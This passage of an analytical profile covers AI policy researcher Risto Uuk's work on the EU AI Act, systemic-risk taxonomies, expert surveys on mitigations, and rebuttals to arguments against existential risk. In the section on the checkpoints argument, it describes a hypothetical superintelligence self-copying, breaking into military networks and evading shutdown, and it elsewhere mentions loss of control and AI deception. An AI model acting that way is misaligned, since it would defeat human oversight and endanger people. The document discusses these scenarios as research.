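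Caroli and Uuk were right about the law, but the companies had a reasonable point about putting it into practice. The Act requires developers to evaluate a model and reduce its systemic risks but doesn't specify how, and the Code's guidance was published 23 days before the deadline. Caroli and Uuk's best answer was that fines for clear breaches were still a year away and the AI Office would give signatories time to adjust, which made a two-year pause hard to justify. Their description of some of the industry's messaging as "propaganda" was less persuasive.

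Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reported. It had called an earlier draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. That report made the opposite complaint, that large companies had succeeded in weakening the Code. Caroli and Uuk agreed, and noted that the drafters had held workshops for model providers that civil society could not attend. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that the controversy would continue but said other countries could learn from the EU's approach.

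The Commission kept to the August date. More than twenty companies signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules. It can request information, evaluate models, demand changes, remove a model from the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office had more than 125 staff when Uuk described these powers in July, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it.

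In the same article, Uuk disputed the idea that ChatGPT had shown the AI Act to be obsolete. In his view, the EU had noticed the gap early and revised the law during negotiations. Boine and Rolnick (2023) were less favourable in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, comparing the effort to fitting "a square peg into a round hole" because the Commission had designed the law for systems with known uses. Uuk acknowledged that critics could reasonably doubt whether a voluntary code could be relied on so heavily, and said that the real test would be enforcement.

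### Appointments outside FLI

Uuk's undated fellowship at the International Strategy Forum may have come before he joined FLI or during his time there.

FLI says Uuk belongs to the Estonian government's "AI advisory board under the Prime Minister". This may be the council that leads Eesti.ai, a national AI programme that Prime Minister Kristen Michal launched on 27 January 2026. The council reports to Michal. The Estonian Government's *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs* (2026) names the chairman, Markus Villig, and four other entrepreneurs. ERR News' *Bolt founder Markus Villig to head up government's AI advisory council* identifies Villig as the founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt. Uuk is not on the list, but the government's announcement also mentions unnamed experts and representatives of research institutions.

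Eesti.ai is almost certainly the board FLI means. The Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), from June, calls it an "advisory board" set up on the prime minister's initiative, which closely matches FLI's description. If so, Uuk joined between the launch in January and 25 May, when his FLI biography already listed the membership. He could have been one of the unnamed experts from the start. But Burns, in *Five men and an algorithm*, counted only five members after the launch and complained that none was an ethicist, a legal scholar or someone with deep experience of AI research, which makes a later appointment somewhat more likely.

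The board's main purpose is economic growth. The government hopes to double the value of Estonians' work by 2035 and to add 20 billion euros to the economy. In June the board backed digital identities for AI agents, which would let people limit what an agent can do. For example, a person could let an agent prepare a payment up to a fixed limit without giving it access to everything else. The proposal is close to Uuk's interest in controlling AI systems, but the government does not say in its account which members developed it.

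## Doctoral research on systemic risks from AI

Alongside his job at FLI, Uuk is a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven. He studies how to assess and mitigate systemic risks from general-purpose AI, according to the Nexa Center's notice of a talk he gave in December 2025. He was affiliated with the university by November 2024, when he listed it as his second affiliation on two papers, and a 2025 paper lists him in the university's Department of Sociology. His biographies don't give a start date or name a supervisor. FLI still described him as a PhD researcher in September 2026.

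One of the two November 2024 papers on his subject lists the risks, and the other is a survey about what would reduce them.

### A taxonomy of systemic risks

The AI Act defines systemic risk and gives examples, but it doesn't give developers a complete list. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) tried to compile one from academic writing. Uuk was the first of eight authors.

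The team first tested two ways of searching Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein, a database that covers law. The looser search returned any document about AI that contained words such as "systemic" and "risk", even far apart. The stricter search required whole phrases such as "systemic risk" or "societal harm". A medical paper about AI, systemic disease and the risk of infection could appear in the looser search but not the stricter one. Three reviewers read the titles and judged 64 of the looser search's 478 results relevant (13 per cent), compared with 143 of the stricter search's 576 (25 per cent), so the team chose the stricter search.

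The search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently read every title and abstract, discussed their disagreements and kept 112. A closer check reduced these to 86. The team then went through the 86 quickly, noting each risk and anything that might cause it, and identified 13 categories and 50 sources of risk.

The table shows five of the categories. The authors list the sources separately, so the pairings follow their descriptions of each source.

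| Category | What it covers | A source that could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI acting against human interests, including after people lose control of it | Goals that differ from what people intended |
| Discrimination | Inequality and bias on a large scale | Incomplete or biased training data |
| Economy | Job losses, greater inequality and financial instability | Automated trading that makes markets more volatile |
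| Environment | Climate change and pollution | Training that uses a lot of energy |
| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and on how people form beliefs | The difficulty of telling synthetic content from authentic content |

The main limitation is that Uuk and colleagues recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible. They listed the categories alphabetically to avoid ranking them. The category for harms to non-humans, which includes the creation of AI that can suffer, is therefore listed on equal terms with discrimination, which AI systems already cause. A regulator could use the list to check for risks it has overlooked, but would need other evidence to decide which to tackle first.

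The search terms also affected the result. The team took them from the Act and from a brief, unstructured reading of the literature. They included "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk", so the search was likely to find papers about losing control of AI. A paper on biased hiring software would appear only if it also contained a phrase such as "societal harm". The team acknowledged that it might have missed important terms.

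The title refers to risks from general-purpose AI, but the authors included papers on any kind of AI in their search. Some of the 50 sources of risk, such as automated trading and business models that depend on advertising, existed long before today's general-purpose models. The authors adopted the Act's definition, which covers only the most advanced models, so some of the sources they list probably fall outside it.

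The authors also argued in their summary that AI providers should be responsible for potential costs to society. That may be right, but the review cannot establish it because it takes no position on whether the risks are real.

The authors called this a first version and said a more thorough reading of the 86 papers was under way. The public record of *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* shows a single submission, on 24 November 2024. In the December 2025 talk, Uuk still presented the same numbers as "early findings", according to the Nexa Center. A finished version does not seem to have appeared.

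The authors had hoped to contribute to the guidance that became the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code's list of risks is much shorter. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports that the Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code acknowledges the wider harms named in the Act, but its specific list barely covers fundamental rights and omits the environment, the economy and discrimination.

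Researchers do not agree on the term either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "systemic risks" for risks from widespread use of AI across society and the economy, and treats misuse and malfunction separately. Using a model to build a chemical weapon would be misuse under that scheme but a systemic risk under the Code. Uuk's taxonomy follows the Act and includes both kinds.

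Uuk was also the sixth of ten authors on a much larger catalogue. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) combines existing classifications of AI risk into one database. It covers 74 frameworks and 1,725 documented risks, most of which fit into 24 groups. Its first author, Peter Slattery, had also worked on the taxonomy.

### What experts think would help

In the companion study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues collected 27 measures from the literature and asked 303 experts whether each would reduce particular systemic risks and whether it was technically feasible. The 76 who responded came from the fields of AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, CBRN risks, and discrimination and bias.

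Many of the measures did well, and three stood out. In every area of risk the survey covered, more than 60 per cent of the experts agreed that each of the three would be effective. More than 40 per cent included each one in their preferred combination of measures.

- **Incident reporting and sharing of security information.** A developer that discovered a trick for getting weapons instructions out of its model, for example, would warn the authorities and other companies whose models might have the same flaw.
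- **Third-party audits before release.** People outside the company examine the model before the public can use it.
- **Risk assessments before release.** The developer works out what harm the model could do, and how likely it is, while there is still time to change the model or hold it back.

The agreement across fields is the most useful result, because specialists in nuclear weapons and discrimination worry about different harms and often favour different policies. A measure that both groups support is therefore a good candidate for a general law.

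It is much harder to conclude that the measures work, because the experts were giving opinions about policies that few companies had followed for long. Experts who agreed that a measure was effective could also disagree about how much it would help, since removing a twentieth of a risk and removing half of it can both count as effective. "Third-party audit" is also a broad term. An auditor with two days and a public chatbot would find less than one with two months and access to the company's internal tests.

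The sample of 76 people was small for five fields, with an average of about 15 in each. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank measures with similar scores. This sample was not random. Three quarters of those approached did not answer, and people who already favoured regulation may have been more willing to take part.

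Three of the six authors, including Uuk, worked at FLI, which had been asking the EU since 2022 for independent assessment before release. The others came from KU Leuven, Stanford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. FLI's involvement doesn't invalidate the answers, but it is a reason to want the result replicated by a team with no position on the law.

A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much risk experts expect to remain. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the 24 groups of risk in the repository Uuk had worked on. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers, over three rounds. The experts estimated the probability that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a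 million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses.

The experts put that probability above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. Among the five most severe risks, AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, had the highest probability, at 21.5 per cent. In a second scenario, with "pragmatic mitigations", only five risks remained above 10 per cent, but all 24 were still above 5 per cent.

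Saeri and colleagues warned that these numbers summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The threshold also groups a financial loss of 100 billion dollars with a million deaths, which would be far worse. The second scenario assumed a package of measures, so it cannot show what audits or incident reports would achieve on their own.

The five stubborn risks are dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; the concentration of power; environmental harm; and inequality and unemployment. The last two reveal a gap in the earlier survey by Uuk and colleagues, which did not draw on labour economics or environmental science as separate fields. Its three leading measures therefore have little support as answers to those two risks. An auditor can test whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, but a model that puts people out of work may be doing what its developer intended. The *International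 AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes the effectiveness of mitigations as uncertain in some areas.

### Arguments against existential risk

Uuk then turned to arguments that fears of an AI catastrophe are misplaced. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noted that critics mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, where they seldom set out every step. The researchers rewrote three common arguments as premises and conclusions and tested each one. They used "existential risk" to mean human extinction, a narrower definition than usual. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published the paper, which Uuk announced on 25 November 2025. He is listed second of seven authors, after the philosopher Torben Swoboda, but it is not known which parts he wrote.

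The Distraction Argument is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now. AlgorithmWatch's Kayser-Bril made a version of it against the AI industry. In the authors' reconstruction, such talk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

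The authors thought the evidence for these effects was poor. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than warnings about extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. The authors also denied that attention is a fixed quantity, although they accepted there could be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data might do little to prevent extinction.

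They were right that the critics had not shown that talk of extinction reduced concern about present harms, but their own evidence doesn't rule it out, because that concern could have grown and still been lower than it would have been without such talk. Much of their evidence on this point came from one blog post. Newsom's veto is also a mixed example, because legislators had to spend time passing the bill before he could veto it.

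Another argument holds that AI can threaten humanity only if human frailties, such as ignorance, carelessness and greed, lead people to build, use or regulate it badly. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and since this is worth doing anyway, there is little need to devote many resources to studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agreed with much of this argument and thought it could encourage effective regulation, but they rejected its conclusion about research on superintelligence. They argued that society can work on both problems, and that people may need to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

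They also found a dilemma in the claim that every existential risk depends on human frailty. If several researchers each publish a harmless discovery and the discoveries combine into something dangerous, a defender of the claim could say that failing to foresee the combination was also a human failing. But then every technological accident counts as human frailty, and the advice to reduce frailty just means telling people to avoid mistakes. This is the paper's best argument because it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

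The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is more optimistic. According to it, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it resources, automate the economy, let it near powerful weapons and fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the argument briefly when he gave the advice "don't build one" to people who feared a doomsday computer.

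The authors had little hope for checkpoints after the creation of a superintelligence, because a system much better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money in financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to turn it off. They found the earlier checkpoint more promising, but it would work only if people recognised the danger in time and then agreed to stop. New abilities have sometimes surprised developers, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that FLI called for in 2023.

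The case against the later checkpoints is weaker than it looks because much of it depends on how superintelligence is defined. If it is defined as better than people at almost everything, it is easy to imagine it defeating any safeguard. How easily a real system could do so would depend on its speed, its access to equipment and how well people had prepared. The 2023 pause is also a limited test, because companies that refused to stop over a disputed danger might act differently if they could all see the danger.

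The paper is much less sympathetic to Pinker than Uuk was in his Estonian years. It concludes that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to pay less attention to existential risk. That conclusion also suits FLI, which organised the pause letter, but the paper sets out its premises clearly enough for readers to check the reasoning.

### Stanford and artificial general intelligence

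On 25 February 2025 Uuk announced that he was joining the Stanford Digital Economy Lab for a research visit. He studied the economic and social effects of advanced AI there, and by December the Nexa Center was describing the visit as recent. His biographies don't list any publications from the visit.

In the slides for a lecture on 22 April, *Artificial Intelligence in Economic and Financial Policy Making*, Uuk (2025) warned that AGI could make machines "perfect substitutes" for human labour, meaning that an employer could replace workers with machines and lose nothing. No worker, however skilled, could then earn more than it cost to run the machine. The World Economic Forum report had described a similar scenario in 2021, but Uuk now treated it as one of several systemic risks, along with loss of control, harmful manipulation and damage to democracy.

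He also set out an argument about automation in four premises:

1. Organisations are adopting AI widely in critical systems such as finance, healthcare and infrastructure.
2. Societies run by people have already increased large risks, including nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.
3. A society run by AI may have higher risks, because AI can make mistakes on its own, has vulnerabilities and unintended effects, and is highly centralised and connected.
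4. AI failures can combine and grow until they reach a systemic level.

He concluded that AI "could pose systemic risks" through its use in critical systems. This follows, but mainly because the conclusion is so weak. "May" and "could" establish only that something is possible, and a government deciding whether to let hospitals automate would need to know how likely it was. The second premise could also support the opposite conclusion, because if people have managed nuclear weapons and the climate badly, AI might manage them better.

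The argument is stronger if it relies on centralisation rather than on how often AI makes mistakes. Suppose three hospitals schedule operations separately, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. Now suppose all three use the same AI system, which has only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. Each hospital is ten times safer, but the chance of all three failing together has risen to one in a thousand. AI could therefore increase systemic risk while reducing the number of ordinary accidents. This meaning of systemic risk is closer to the financial one than to the Act's, so it suited a lecture on financial policy.

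Uuk did not predict when AGI would arrive. He quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said it could take a few years or decades and that people should plan for both. But Uuk rejected the idea that AGI was inevitable. It "isn't gravity", he wrote, since a few people in a few companies were leading the race to build it. He pointed out that societies had restricted or prohibited technologies such as nuclear weapons, human cloning and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, as well as activities during the Covid-19 lockdowns.

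Of these examples, human cloning supports him best because countries banned it before anyone had done it, though few companies stood to make money from it. Nuclear weapons are a weaker example because governments limited their spread only after building them, and inspectors can look for uranium and large industrial plants, whereas people can copy software. The lockdowns were temporary. The main objection to expecting similar restraint with AGI is that none of the four involved giving up a product that promised its owners much of the world's income.

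The paper with Swoboda raises much the same problem, which is that competing companies probably would not agree to stop. This is compatible with Uuk's claim in the lecture that people could choose not to build AGI, since the paper explains why they might fail to make that choice. His case is stronger while few companies are involved, because a government has fewer firms to regulate, but it would weaken if the technology became cheap enough for many others to develop.

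His alternative was "tool AI", a term for systems that do particular jobs under human control. His examples included a Danish company whose AI nursing assistant is meant to reduce patient falls, and an Estonian one that helps banks detect money laundering. He made a similar point to The Creative Process, saying that people could gain some of AI's benefits if they avoided extinction, mass surveillance and other very bad outcomes. In October 2025 Uuk also shared a social media post calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be made safe. That position is stronger than anything in the slides, but reposting a message is weaker evidence of his views than writing one.

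Uuk is developing these ideas in a book for Wiley with Lode Lauwaert, a philosopher at KU Leuven who also worked on the taxonomy and the paper about existential risk. Uuk announced the book on 9 October 2025 under the tentative title *The AI Safety Endgame*. In its announcement of his talk that December, the Nexa Center described the book as a strategic guide to long-term AI safety. It has since been retitled *The AI Endgame*, and the Future of Life Institute still listed it as forthcoming in September 2026.
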